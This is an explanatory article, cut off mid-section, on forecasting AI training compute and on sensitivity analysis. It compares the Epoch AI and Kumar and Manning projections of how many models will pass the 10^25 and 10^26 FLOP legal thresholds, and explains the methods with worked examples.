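# Sensitivity analysis in AI compute forecasting: which inputs matter most

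## What does a compute forecast predict, and what goes into it?

A compute forecast estimates how much computation developers will use to train future AI models. A model learns during training, when computers run large amounts of text, images or other data through it and gradually adjust its internal numbers, called parameters. The total number of arithmetic operations this takes is the model's training compute, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations, such as adding or multiplying two numbers). Forecasters follow this total because it roughly tracks what a model can do and what it costs to make, and because several laws now apply only to models above a stated amount of training compute. Every compute forecast rests on assumptions about money, chips and time. In a sensitivity analysis, forecasters change those assumptions to see which ones the result depends on.

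FLOP, a count of operations, is easy to confuse with FLOP/s, the number of operations per second. FLOP is to FLOP/s as distance is to speed. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of an NVIDIA A100, an older AI chip with a top speed of 312 trillion FLOP/s. Running at that speed for a week, it performs 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP. One A100 would need about ten thousand years to reach 10^26 FLOP, so developers train on tens of thousands of chips at once.

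Numbers this large are easiest to compare by their exponents. An increase of one in the exponent, such as from 10^25 to 10^26, is an order of magnitude, or a factor of ten. The largest run, or the frontier, is the training run that uses the most compute in a given year. Heim and Koessler put the growth of training compute at about fourfold a year since 2010. If the largest run grows at that pace, its compute will increase by an order of magnitude roughly every 20 months.

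### The legal thresholds

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which someone counts or regulates a model. Heim and Koessler defend thresholds as a first filter because a developer can estimate training compute before training starts, and an outsider such as a cloud provider can check it. Compute is a crude proxy for danger, since some very large models may be harmless and some small ones may be dangerous. They therefore argue that exceeding a threshold should trigger a closer look at a model but should not determine which safeguards it needs.

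Someone has to examine the models above a compute threshold, and that work grows with the number of models. In the spring of 2025, the research institute Epoch AI published a forecast of that number in *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?*, and Kumar and Manning published another in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*. Epoch AI concluded that a regulator with a fixed threshold would have to either expand its capacity or raise the threshold over time.

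The EU AI Act sets the lower of the two compute thresholds in common use. Under *Article 51*, a general-purpose model is presumed to have "high impact capabilities" if its cumulative training compute is greater than 10^25 FLOP. Such a model counts as posing systemic risk, and its provider must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The Commission can also designate a model on other grounds, so the number of models above 10^25 FLOP only approximates the number to which these duties apply.

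The Commission can change the figure through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation. Amendments to the Act entered into force on July 27, 2026, but Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* explains that they mainly delay the rules for high-risk systems and do not change the duties on general-purpose models. The later text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents* still has 10^25. Enforcement did change. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

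American measures have mostly used a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, and their legal standing has been less stable. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, required developers to notify the government about models above that threshold. President Trump revoked it in January 2025. In the same month, the Commerce Department issued the AI Diffusion Framework, an export-control rule that used the same threshold to define "controlled models". Exporting the weights (learned parameters) of these models required a licence in many cases.

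In May 2025, Commerce announced that it planned to rescind the Diffusion Framework and would not enforce it in the meantime. People often describe this as a withdrawal, but the law firm Pillsbury, writing after a May 2026 decision by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, advised exporters that the rule remained legally in effect. A replacement rule formally ended the framework on November 19, 2026. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the replacement also removed the control on model weights.

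The 10^26-operation threshold now appears mainly in state law. California's SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed on September 29, 2025, covers "frontier models" trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, according to Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). The law has been in force since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act uses the same threshold, and Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* dates its final version to March 27, 2026. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and the state has already opened its registration portal. Both laws put heavier duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Illinois has a similar law, SB 315, which also starts in January 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*.

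Congress could override part of these laws. No federal statute does so yet, but *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) describes a pending bill, the FRONTIER Act, that would limit new state duties on AI developers. The compute thresholds could also fall. California's legislators wrote in SB 53's findings that models behind the frontier may one day pose catastrophic risk and need further legislation (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). Forecasters therefore have reason to estimate how many models will use far less compute than the largest training run.

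Laws and researchers differ on which operations to count. California includes later fine-tuning (further training on narrower data) and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), and National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* reports the same for New York. The recitals of the EU Act include fine-tuning and also synthetic data generation. In 2024, Heim and Koessler favored counting only pre-training, the initial large run, because fine-tuning usually added about 1%, and about 14% in the largest case they knew of. Developers have since put far more compute into reinforcement learning, so leaving it out could now wrongly place a model below a compute threshold.

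### From dollars to operations

Forecasters could simply extend the historical curve of training compute. It is more informative to break the largest run into parts and forecast each one:

**Compute of the largest run = investment × hardware price-performance × utilisation × run duration**

Investment is the purchase cost of the computing cluster: the chips, the servers around them, and the switches and cables that connect them. Hardware price-performance is the FLOP/s that a dollar of this equipment provides. Utilisation is the share of the chips' peak speed that a training run achieves. It is always well below 100%, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another. Run duration is how long the run lasts. The units work out: dollars times FLOP/s per dollar gives FLOP/s, and multiplying by seconds gives FLOP. (Epoch AI folds utilisation into price-performance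 and so has three factors instead of four. The product is the same.)

Suppose a training run uses a $3 billion cluster of NVIDIA H100s, the chip from which Epoch AI starts its projection. An installed H100, with its share of the server and network, costs between $24,000 and $48,000, so $36,000 is a reasonable middle value. Its peak speed is 990 × 10^12 FLOP/s for 16-bit numbers. Suppose also that the run achieves 40% of that speed and lasts 100 days.

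| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | $3 billion ÷ $36,000 | about 83,000 |
| Peak speed of the cluster | 83,000 × 990 × 10^12 FLOP/s | about 8.2 × 10^19 FLOP/s |
| Achieved speed | 40% of peak | about 3.3 × 10^19 FLOP/s |
| Training compute | achieved speed × 8.64 million seconds | about 2.9 × 10^26 FLOP |

The result is 29 times the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP and nearly three times the Californian threshold of 10^26 FLOP. This cluster would pass the European threshold on the fourth day and the Californian one after about five weeks.

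The $3 billion is the price of the cluster, not the cost of the run, because the owner can train something else on the chips after the 100 days are over. Epoch AI assumes in a side calculation that hardware loses 36% of its value per year. At that rate, the cluster loses roughly $350 million in value during the run. Electricity and salaries add to the cost of the run.

### Inputs that nobody knows exactly

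Almost every number in that example could have been different. Epoch AI allows for utilisation anywhere from 20% to 60%, and for an H100 peak speed as high as 1,979 × 10^12 FLOP/s, because the chip runs about twice as fast with shorter, 8-bit numbers. A forecaster therefore describes each input with a probability distribution, which gives the values the input might take and how likely each one is. For example, utilisation of 35% might be quite likely, and 15% possible but unlikely.

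A confidence interval summarizes a distribution with two numbers. If the forecaster's assumptions are right, an 80% interval has an 80% chance of containing the true value, usually with a 10% chance on either side. Kumar and Manning give 90% intervals, such as 45 to 148 models above 10^26 FLOP by the end of 2028, while Epoch AI gives 80% intervals. A 90% interval is wider than an 80% interval drawn from the same beliefs, so the widths of the two forecasts' intervals are not directly comparable.

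Combining the uncertainties in several inputs by multiplying all the low values together, and then all the high ones, gives a range that is too wide to be an 80% interval. For the $3 billion cluster, that range runs from 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP (expensive chips, slow number format, 20% utilisation) to 1.3 × 10^27, a factor of 12. If each of the three inputs has a one-in-ten chance of falling at or below its low value, and they vary independently, the chance of all three doing so is one in a thousand.

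A Monte Carlo simulation handles this properly. The computer draws one value at random from each input's distribution, works out the result, and records it. It then does this again, thousands of times. The recorded results form a distribution of their own, and cutting off the lowest and highest tenth leaves an 80% interval. For the example, suppose that each range above is an 80% interval with a bell-shaped distribution on a scale of orders of magnitude. The simulation then gives an interval of about 1.8 × 10^26 to 7.7 × 10^26 FLOP, a factor of a little over four. (Its middle value, 3.7 × 10^26, is higher than the 2.9 × 10^26 in the table because the table used the slower number format.)

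Even this assumes that the inputs are independent, which they may not be. An H100 at 50% utilisation in 16-bit runs at the same speed as one at 25% in 8-bit, and Epoch AI notes that its starting point could represent either. If the faster format tends to come with lower utilisation, the two uncertainties partly cancel and the true interval is narrower.

A Monte Carlo simulation shows how uncertain a forecast is, but it does not by itself show where the uncertainty comes from. To find the source, a sensitivity analysis measures how much the forecast would change if one input varied as far as it plausibly could. The formula multiplies four factors, so doubling any one of them doubles the result. Their relative importance therefore depends on how much each might really vary. In the example, going from 20% to 60% utilisation triples the compute, while going from the highest chip price to the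 lowest only doubles it, so somebody trying to improve that forecast should look into utilisation first.

### Three different outputs

The answer also depends on which output is being forecast. A compute forecast can predict the size of the largest run in a given year, in FLOP. It can also predict a crossing date, when the largest run first passes a threshold. The 10^26 FLOP threshold has already been passed, and the first model above it in Epoch AI's dataset was xAI's Grok-3, from February 2025. A third possible output is a model count, the number of models above a threshold, which can cover either new models in one year or the cumulative total. The distinction between annual and cumulative counts matters a good deal when the number grows every year. Epoch AI's headline figure of over 200 models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2030 is cumulative.

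The same change can affect these outputs differently. Suppose that chips in 2028 provide twice as much speed per dollar as expected, for every developer, and nothing else changes. The largest run doubles. The crossing date for 10^26 doesn't change because it has already passed, though the date for some higher threshold may come sooner. The count of new models above 10^26 rises only by the number that would otherwise have fallen between 5 × 10^25 and 10^26, which could be many or hardly any.

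Suppose instead that developers release twice as many models of every size below the largest run. The count roughly doubles, while the largest run and every crossing date stay the same. The four-factor formula would give the same result, because it describes a single training run. To forecast the count, a forecaster also needs the total number of models per year and the compute distribution, which is how those models are spread across sizes relative to the largest run.

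## How do the projections turn inputs into a number of models?

Epoch AI estimates the size of the year's largest training run and then fills in the smaller models beneath it. Kumar and Manning start with all the computing power used for AI worldwide and divide it in stages down to individual models. Their forecasts for the late 2020s are fairly close, but their inputs are quite different, and a sensitivity test can vary only the inputs that a projection contains.

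### Epoch AI: from one cluster to a year's models

Epoch AI uses six inputs. Investment, hardware price-performance and run duration determine the size of the largest run. The total number of models per year, the number of models using more than 10% of the largest run's compute, and the historical compute distribution determine how many models fall at each level of compute below it. The counts cover only "notable" models, a category that leaves out many smaller ones.

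In the median scenario, investment starts at about $3 billion at the beginning of 2025, close to the estimated $4 billion cost of the cluster on which xAI trained Grok-3. It reaches $200 billion by 2030. Price-performance grows 1.3-fold a year from its H100 level, and run duration grows by about 13% a year from 100 days. At the middle of each range, a dollar of hardware bought about 1.4 × 10^10 FLOP/s in mid-2023, after allowing for utilisation, and buys about 7.9 × 10^10 by the start of 2030. A $200 billion cluster then achieves 1.6 × 10^22 FLOP/s and performs about 2.5 × 10^29 FLOP in a 184-day run, which is 2,500 times the Californian threshold.

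Epoch AI inferred the growth of investment from the historical growth of training compute, 4.6-fold a year, rather than measuring it directly. Dividing out the growth in price-performance and run duration left roughly threefold growth in spending. The estimate for investment therefore depends on the other two inputs. If hardware had improved faster than 1.3-fold a year, the same data would imply slower growth in investment, and the size of the largest run would not change. Raising price-performance while holding investment fixed ignores this dependence. That makes sense for exploring what happens if future chips beat the trend, but less sense as a correction to the past trend.

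The compute distribution is a histogram that gives the proportion of models at a tenth of the largest run's compute, at a hundredth, and so on. To build it, Epoch AI took the notable models of 2010 to 2024, fitted a straight line to the growth of their compute on a logarithmic scale, and recorded how far each model fell above or below the line. It then rescaled these distances so that the largest run equals 1. A few models are at the frontier, and many use far less compute. The shape varies a lot from year to year, but Epoch AI found no clear trend and so used the whole period.

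That histogram describes the past, but the number of developers who can keep up with the leader may change, so Epoch AI reshapes it to fit the assumed number of models near the largest run. In the median scenario for 2030, 11 of the year's 162 models, or about 7%, use more than 10% of the largest run's compute. Epoch AI therefore truncates the histogram so that 7% of it lies above that threshold. This changes the sizes of the smaller models, but not the total number of models or the size of the largest run.

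In the last step, the computer draws 162 values from the reshaped histogram and multiplies each by the compute of the largest run. If the largest run uses 2.5 × 10^29 FLOP, a draw of 0.001 gives a model of 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP, which counts towards the 10^26 total. A draw of 0.0001 gives 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, which passes only the European threshold. Adding up the yearly counts gives the cumulative count.

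### Three scenarios for 2030

Epoch AI ran this calculation for three scenarios. Investment, the total number of models and the number near the largest run are scenario inputs, which take a different path in each scenario. Price-performance, run duration and the historical distribution are fixed inputs, which have the same probability distribution in all three scenarios.

| 2030 | Conservative | Median | Aggressive |
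|---|---|---|---|
| Investment in the largest run | $30 billion | $200 billion | $1 trillion |
| Notable models per year | 68 | 162 | 310 |
| Models above 10% of the largest run | 3 | 11 | 56 |
| Cumulative models above 10^26 FLOP | 61 | 235 | 528 |

The investment figures are based partly on extrapolation and partly on scenarios for the AI business. In the conservative scenario, developers finish the clusters that were under construction in 2025, progress disappoints, and spending levels off. In the aggressive scenario, investors become convinced that AI will soon automate much of the economy, and developers overcome bureaucratic delays in construction.

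For the number of models, the median scenario continues the 18% annual growth seen since 2010. The conservative scenario adds only three or four models each year. A straight line of this kind fits the data for 2010 to 2024 slightly better than exponential growth does, but Epoch AI kept the exponential for its median because it fits better over a longer period and because AI publications have also grown exponentially. The aggressive scenario uses 25% growth, the rate up to 2021, on the assumption that the slight fall since then only reflects delays in adding models to the dataset. (Epoch AI is not quite consistent here. Its discussion of the dataset gives 140 models for 2030 from the same 18% trend, not 162. The difference is about one year's growth.)

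The number of models near the largest run is the input with the weakest evidence. Its historical trend is so faint that a constant three per year, the historical median, is a reasonable guess, and the conservative scenario uses it. The median scenario assumes 11% annual growth. The aggressive scenario assumes that 18% of all notable models are near the largest run. Epoch AI chose this figure mainly to match a forecast its staff had made in July 2024, so the 56 in the table is largely a judgement. In March 2025, thirteen staff members also forecast both this input and investment, and the scenarios roughly follow their averages.

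The range from 61 to 528 is not a confidence interval. The conservative scenario sets all three inputs low, and Epoch AI concedes that low investment and a high concentration of compute need not occur together. Each scenario has its own 80% interval, which comes only from the fixed inputs.

In the median scenario, Epoch AI projects about 10 models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2026, 30 by 2027, 80 by 2028 and 235 by 2030. That means about 20 new models in 2026, 50 in 2027, and an average of nearly 80 a year in 2028 and 2029. The scenarios differ more at higher thresholds. The first model above 10^28 FLOP appears in 2027 in the aggressive scenario, 2028 in the median and 2029 in the conservative one.

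These counts cannot exceed the total number of notable models. Starting from Epoch AI's extrapolated 61 notable models in 2025, growth of 18% a year gives a total of about 436 over the five years to the end of 2029. The median count of 235 is more than half of that total. However large the largest run becomes, only the remaining models can be added to the count, which partly explains why a 33-fold range in investment corresponds to less than a ninefold range in the counts.

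The six inputs don't guarantee that enough chips or electricity will exist. To check this, Epoch AI added up the compute of all the projected models, which in the median scenario came to about five times that of the largest run. It then calculated how many chips would be needed to do that much computation in a year, and how much power they would use. Early versions of the projections required too much power, so Epoch AI lowered the 2030 investment to the figures in the table. The median had been about $300 billion, and the aggressive figure had been about twice its current value. After the cuts, training would still need about 50 gigawatts in the median scenario, compared with the roughly 100 gigawatts that Epoch AI expected for all AI data centers in 2030. The aggressive scenario would need 700 gigawatts, which Epoch AI calls plausible but unlikely.

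The lower median doesn't fit the stated growth rate very well. If investment started at $3 billion at the beginning of 2025 and tripled every year, it would pass $200 billion before the end of 2028. To reach $200 billion at the start of 2030, it would have to grow about 2.3-fold a year.

### Kumar and Manning: dividing up the world's compute

Kumar and Manning start with the compute used for all AI work worldwide, including running finished models for customers. They assume this total grows about 4.1-fold a year, a weighted average of two growth rates, 3.4 and 6.3, with three times as much weight on the lower one: (3 × 3.4 + 6.3) ÷ 4 ≈ 4.1. A share of the total goes to training. The largest-run share, L, is the fraction of that training compute used in the year's largest run, which sets the frontier. If developers use 10^28 FLOP for training in a year and L is 20%, the largest run is 2 ×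 10^27 FLOP.

To spread the compute over models of different sizes, they use the rule

**A(m) = m^k**

Here m is a model's training compute as a fraction of the largest run's. A(m) is the share of the year's training compute that goes to models of that size or smaller. The allocation exponent, k, sets how strongly compute is concentrated in the biggest models. When k = 1, models below a tenth of the largest run's size receive 10% of the compute, and models below a hundredth receive 1%. When k = 0.8, those shares rise to about 16% and 2.5%.

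These are shares of compute, and a regulator wants numbers of models. Dividing the compute in each size band by the size of the models in it gives the number. For the example above, with k = 1, a smooth version of the calculation gives:

| Size of model | Share of training compute | Number of models |
|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10^26 to 2 × 10^27 FLOP | 90% | 11.5 |
| 2 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26 FLOP | 9% | 11.5 |
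| 2 × 10^24 to 2 × 10^25 FLOP | 0.9% | 11.5 |

Each band gets a tenth as much compute as the one above it, but its models are also a tenth of the size, so the numbers are equal. In general, when k = 1, the number of models larger than a fraction *a* of the largest run is

**(1/L) × ln(1/a)**

where ln is the natural logarithm. For other values of k, the expression k/(1 − k) × (a^(k−1) − 1) replaces the logarithm. In the example, 10^26 FLOP is a twentieth of the largest run, so the year brings 5 × ln(20), or about 15, new models above it. About 26 exceed 10^25 FLOP. Lowering k to 0.8 hardly changes the count above 10^26 (16 models) but raises the count above 10^25 to 38, because the extra compute goes to small models and pays for a lot of them.

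The number of models within a given distance of the largest run depends only on L and k. Total compute is not in the formula, but it sets the size of the largest run and therefore how far below it a fixed threshold lies. This fits Kumar and Manning's forecast, in which the number of new models within a factor of ten of the largest run stays at 14 to 16 a year from 2025 to 2028. Epoch AI's median scenario has fewer than that even in 2030.

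Their median forecast is 165 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028 (90% interval: 103 to 306) and 81 above 10^26 FLOP (45 to 148). Both counts are cumulative. Epoch AI's median forecast is 80 models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2028, about a year sooner. The two forecasts are close given how differently the groups worked, but they are not independent because both relied on Epoch AI's dataset of past models.

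### Where the growth rates come from

The rate of 3.4 comes from *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to *AI 2027*, which is a scenario in which AI overtakes human researchers during 2027. Dean forecasts that the compute available to the leading AI company will grow 3.4-fold a year. This combines two growth rates: the world's stock of AI chips, measured by processing power, grows 2.25-fold a year, and the leading company's share of it grows about 1.5-fold a year. Kumar and Manning used the company's rate as if it described all AI compute.

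Putting 2.25 into the same weighted average gives 3.3 instead of 4.1. After three years, the total would be about half as large, but the number of models would fall by much less than half. In the worked example, halving the total removes 3.5 models (5 × ln 2) from the year's count above any threshold below the largest run.

Later measurements reduce the problem somewhat. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) estimates that global AI computing capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, which happens to be close to the misread 3.4. But that period includes a surge in chip sales. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, the computing power of the chips sold each quarter grew roughly sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If sales keep growing at that pace, growth in the total stock will also settle towards 2.5-fold a year. A rate of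 4.1 through 2028 therefore looks high.

The assumption that 40% of compute goes to training also comes from Dean. The figure describes a leading company modeled on OpenAI, and Dean labels that part of the forecast a best guess. It fits the world as a whole poorly. Dean estimates that Google and Meta used only about 30% of their AI chips to develop advanced AI in 2024, with most of the rest running recommendation systems, and Epoch AI concludes that most AI compute probably doesn't go to frontier AI. If the training share stays constant, it affects the level of training compute but not its growth rate. However, Dean expects the leading company's share to fall to 20% by the end of 2027 as research experiments take up more of its chips, which would make its training compute grow more slowly than its total compute.

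Dean breaks the 2.25-fold annual growth into better chips (1.35-fold) and more chips (1.65-fold), but Kumar and Manning make another mistake by swapping the two rates. The product is the same, so their baseline forecast doesn't change, but a test that used their rates and slowed or stopped chip improvement would remove too much growth.

### Which inputs can a test vary?

| Quantity | Epoch AI | Kumar and Manning |
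|---|---|---|
| Investment | input | absent |
| Hardware price-performance | input | absent, though better chips are part of compute growth |
| Run duration | input | absent |
| Total AI compute | not modeled, though total training compute serves as a check | input |
| Share of compute used for training | absent | input |
| Largest run | investment × price-performance × duration | L × total training compute |
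| Number of models per year | input | result |
| Compute distribution | historical histogram, reshaped | A(m) = m^k |

In Epoch AI's projection, if the developer of the largest model trains for twice as long on the same cluster, the compute used in the largest run doubles. Every other model's size is a fraction of the largest run, so their sizes double too, and more models pass 10^26 FLOP.

Kumar and Manning's projection has no duration input. The nearest equivalent is to double L, because the largest run now uses twice as much of a fixed total. In the worked example, L rises from 20% to 40% and the largest run from 2 × 10^27 to 4 × 10^27 FLOP. The number of new models above 10^26 falls from 15 to about 9, since less compute is left for other models. The same event therefore lowers the count in this projection but raises it in the other.

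The better answer depends on where the extra compute comes from. If chips are scarce and the long training run displaces other training, Kumar and Manning's arithmetic is closer to what would happen. If the cluster would otherwise have been serving customers, the long run doesn't reduce the compute for training other models, and the count above 10^26 shouldn't fall. The count rises in Epoch AI's model only because the model assumes that other developers also train for longer, which is plausible if they are all responding to the same pressures.

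Investment raises a similar difficulty because Kumar and Manning's calculation does not include spending. If a company spends twice as much on its cluster, a forecaster using their model must decide whether chipmakers produce more chips, which raises total compute, or the company outbids its rivals for existing chips, which raises L. Epoch AI's model does not require that choice. Higher investment moves its whole distribution up, and limits on supply enter only through the check on power.

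Hardware is the least straightforward of the three. Better chips are one part of the growth in the world's compute, so a forecaster can split the growth rate and vary that part. But Dean's 1.35 measures processing power per unit of chip area, whereas Epoch AI's price-performance measures it per dollar. A chip could improve on one measure but not the other, for example if its maker raised the price in line with its speed. A forecaster who tested "hardware progress" in both models and compared the results would therefore be comparing the effects of two different quantities.

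### What counts as a notable model

Both projections learn from Epoch AI's dataset, which leaves out most small models. As of June 2026, Epoch AI calls a model notable if it meets at least one of these conditions:

- it advanced the state of the art, typically on a recognized benchmark;
- it has over 5,000 citations;
- it has over a million monthly users;
- its training cost more than $1 million in 2023 dollars, or 1% of the cost of the most expensive model so far, whichever is greater;
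- it has comparable historical significance, or Epoch AI's staff judge it equally notable.

These rules have become stricter since the projections came out. The citation requirement was 1,000 in April 2025, and Epoch AI's public page for the dataset still gives that figure. Repeating the calculations with current data might therefore produce different totals even for past years. "Notable" also differs from "frontier", which Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* (2025) defines as being among the ten largest models by training compute at the time of release.

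Stanford HAI, which uses the same dataset, warns that the dataset is a manual selection and not a census. It strongly favors industry, with 87 of the 95 notable models from 2025 coming from companies and one from a university. This may be partly because a large commercial model qualifies on cost the day it is released, while a small academic one may need years to collect enough citations.

The filter excludes few models at the frontier, because a very large model nearly always costs enough to qualify. It excludes most models trained with less compute. When Epoch AI made its projection in 2025, it knew of at least 324 models that were probably above 10^23 FLOP. Of these, 156 were notable, and only 84 of the notable models had an estimate of their training compute. The projection extrapolates from notable models with compute estimates, so a count of models above 10^23 FLOP could be too low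 by a factor of four.

Missing compute estimates should become less of a problem, because the number of notable models with estimates has grown faster than the number of all notable models. Extrapolating both trends to 2030 gives 140 models a year with estimates, out of 155 notable models. The estimates themselves can be rough. Epoch AI labels each one as accurate to within a factor of 3, 10 or 30, so some models near a threshold may be on the wrong side of it.

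The dataset also omits models that developers never announce. The projection counts only new training runs. For example, DeepSeek-R1 is a further-trained version of DeepSeek-V3, so Epoch AI counts the two as one model. Kumar and Manning also leave out later adaptations. Guidelines for the EU AI Act treat a modified model as a new one if the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. As developers use more compute for reinforcement learning, more of these variants could count as separate models under the law.

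The undercount at a fixed threshold grows over time. In early 2025, a model above 10^26 FLOP was at the frontier and almost certain to be in the dataset. In the median scenario for 2030, a model of 10^26 FLOP uses only 0.04% as much compute as the largest run. It would probably fall well short of the 1% cost rule, and would need many users, many citations or a record score to count as notable. The median count of 235 is therefore probably too low as an estimate of all models above the threshold. The gap should be widest in the aggressive scenario, where the largest run is five times larger than in the median scenario, and narrower in the conservative one, so the true range between the scenarios is probably wider than 61 to 528.

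## How do you test which assumption drives a forecast?

People often use the term "sensitivity analysis" for a calculation that only measures how uncertain a forecast is. *Why so many published sensitivity analyses are false* (Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 280 highly cited papers from 19 fields and found that 24 measured only the overall uncertainty, without tracing it to its sources.

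Forecasters usually have one of two aims. In factor prioritisation, they look for the input most worth researching, the one whose true value, if known, would narrow the forecast most. In factor fixing, they look for inputs they can set to a single number without noticeably changing the result, so that they have less to estimate and explain. (Epoch AI's "fixed" inputs still vary within each scenario, so they are not fixed in this sense.) Some inputs are neither important enough to research first nor minor enough to fix.

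### Changing one input at a time

In a one-at-a-time test, the forecaster sets every input to a central value, moves one of them to its low value and then its high value, and records the output each time. That input then goes back to the center before the next one moves. For the $3 billion H100 cluster with its 100-day run, central values give 3.7 × 10^26 FLOP, and the test gives:

| Input | Range | Training compute (FLOP) | High ÷ low |
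|---|---|---|---|
| Utilisation | 20% to 60% | 2.1 × 10^26 to 6.4 × 10^26 | 3 |
| Cost per installed chip | $48,000 to $24,000 | 2.6 × 10^26 to 5.2 × 10^26 | 2 |
| Peak speed | 990 to 1,979 × 10^12 FLOP/s | 2.6 × 10^26 to 5.2 × 10^26 | 2 |

A tornado chart draws each row as a horizontal bar, with the longest at the top. It can summarize many inputs, but it shows only the ends of each range. Eschenbach (1992), in *Spiderplots versus Tornado Diagrams for Sensitivity Analysis*, recommends often pairing it with a spiderplot, which gives more detail about fewer inputs. A spiderplot also shows how far an input would have to move to reach a break-even point. In a compute forecast, that point could be a legal threshold such as 10^26 FLOP. Utilisation would have to fall to about 9% before this run dropped below it.

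### Response and range

The length of a bar depends on how strongly the output responds to the input, and on how far the input can plausibly move. An elasticity measures only the response. For small changes,

**elasticity = percentage change in output ÷ percentage change in input**

In the four-factor formula for the largest run, every elasticity is 1, so only the ranges can rank the inputs.

The number of models above a compute threshold can grow more slowly than total compute. In the worked example of Kumar and Manning's method, with a largest run of 2 × 10^27 FLOP and a largest-run share of 20%, about 15 new models exceed 10^26 FLOP. A 1% rise in total compute adds 5 × ln(1.01), or about 0.05 models. This is a third of a percent of the count, so the elasticity is about 0.33.

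The textbook *Global Sensitivity Analysis. The Primer* (Saltelli, Ratto and colleagues, 2008) shows why an input's range matters. Its example model adds up four independent inputs, each multiplied by 2, so a one-unit change in any of them changes the output by the same amount. But their standard deviations, which measure how widely they vary, are 1, 2, 3 and 4. The input that varies most causes 53% of the variance in the output, and the one that varies least causes only 3%.

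The ranges chosen for the inputs can affect the results of a sensitivity analysis more than the choice of method. Newman, Naha and colleagues (2025), in *Global sensitivity analysis workflows and rankings*, applied seven methods to three computer models of rivers, water quality and crops. The methods mostly ranked the inputs alike, but the results depended heavily on the ranges the researchers chose. A forecaster who gives an input too narrow a range will make it look unimportant under any of these methods.

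### Dividing up the variance

For a product of independent inputs, there is an exact way to turn ranges into shares. Let C be the compute of the largest run, I investment, P price-performance, U utilisation and D run duration. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

**ln C = ln I + ln P + ln U + ln D**

The variance of a quantity, written Var, is its average squared distance from its mean. When independent quantities are added, their variances add too:

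**Var(ln C) = Var(ln I) + Var(ln P) + Var(ln U) + Var(ln D)**

Each input's share of the forecast's log-variance is its own log-variance divided by the total. For example, investment's share is Var(ln I) ÷ Var(ln C). If an input has a constant elasticity other than 1, its log-variance must first be multiplied by the square of that elasticity.

In the H100 example, investment and duration are given, and P is peak speed divided by cost per chip. If the inputs have bell-shaped distributions on a logarithmic scale, and each range covers 80% of its distribution, each input's share of the variance is proportional to the squared logarithm of its high-to-low ratio. That ratio is 3 for utilisation and 2 for both chip cost and peak speed, which gives (ln 3)² = 1.21 for utilisation and (ln 2)² = 0.48 for each of the others. The total is 2.17, so utilisation accounts for 56% of the variance and the other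 two for 22% each. Because the logarithms are squared, utilisation's share is 2.5 times as large as chip cost's, although its bar on the logarithmic scale is only 1.6 times as long.

These shares indicate how much research on each input could narrow the forecast. The 80% interval for this run spans a factor of about 4.4. Knowing utilisation exactly would reduce that to 2.7, while knowing the chip cost exactly would reduce it only to 3.7. The interval's width depends on the square root of the variance, so fixing an input with a small share narrows the interval by even less than that share suggests. For example, fixing an input that has 5% of the variance narrows the interval by only about 2.5% on the logarithmic scale.

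### What a one-at-a-time test misses

Suppose forecasters expect next year's largest training run to use 2 × 10^27 FLOP, and a regulator wants to know whether it will exceed 10^28. Investment and run duration might each be three times the expected value.

| | Duration as expected | Duration tripled |
|---|---|---|
| **Investment as expected** | 2 × 10^27 FLOP | 6 × 10^27 FLOP |
| **Investment tripled** | 6 × 10^27 FLOP | 1.8 × 10^28 FLOP |

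Only the bottom right cell, where both inputs are tripled, passes the 10^28 threshold. A one-at-a-time test that starts from the expected values triples each input alone, which leaves the run below the threshold, so both bars in the tornado chart have zero length and neither input seems to matter. If the test had started from the bottom right cell, returning either input to its expected value would have taken the run back below the threshold, and both would have looked decisive.

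This is an interaction, meaning that changing two inputs together has a different effect from the sum of changing each alone. The inputs don't interact in ln C, where their effects add up, but they do when the forecast is about passing a threshold. Interactions are therefore hard to avoid in forecasts of how many models will pass a threshold.

Saltelli and Annoni (2010), in *How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis*, use geometry to show how much varying one input at a time can miss. With three inputs, the possible combinations form a cube. Moving one input at a time from the center reaches the middle of each face but never a corner, so every point tested lies within the largest ball that fits inside the cube. That ball fills about half of the cube. The equivalent ball fills 8% of the space with six inputs, the number in Epoch AI's projection, and 0.25% with ten.

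Testing inputs one at a time leaves combinations of changes untested. This does no harm if the effects add up, as they do in a linear model, because a forecaster can then calculate the effect of changing several inputs together from the effects of changing each one alone. But in the review by Saltelli and colleagues, 34% of the papers tested inputs one at a time, while only 7% had a demonstrably linear model.

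### First-order and total indices

Variance-based indices, also called Sobol' indices after the mathematician Ilya Sobol', let all the inputs vary at once. Write Y for the output and X_i for the input of interest. The first-order index is

**S_i = Var(E[Y | X_i]) ÷ Var(Y)**

E means "the average of", and the vertical bar means "given". To calculate S_i, the forecaster fixes X_i at one value, lets the other inputs vary, and averages the output, then repeats this for other values of X_i. S_i is the variance of those averages divided by the output's total variance. On a scatterplot of the output against X_i, this amounts to dividing the points into thin vertical slices and measuring how much the average height varies between slices.

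The total index also includes every interaction that involves the input:

**T_i = E[Var(Y | all inputs except X_i)] ÷ Var(Y)**

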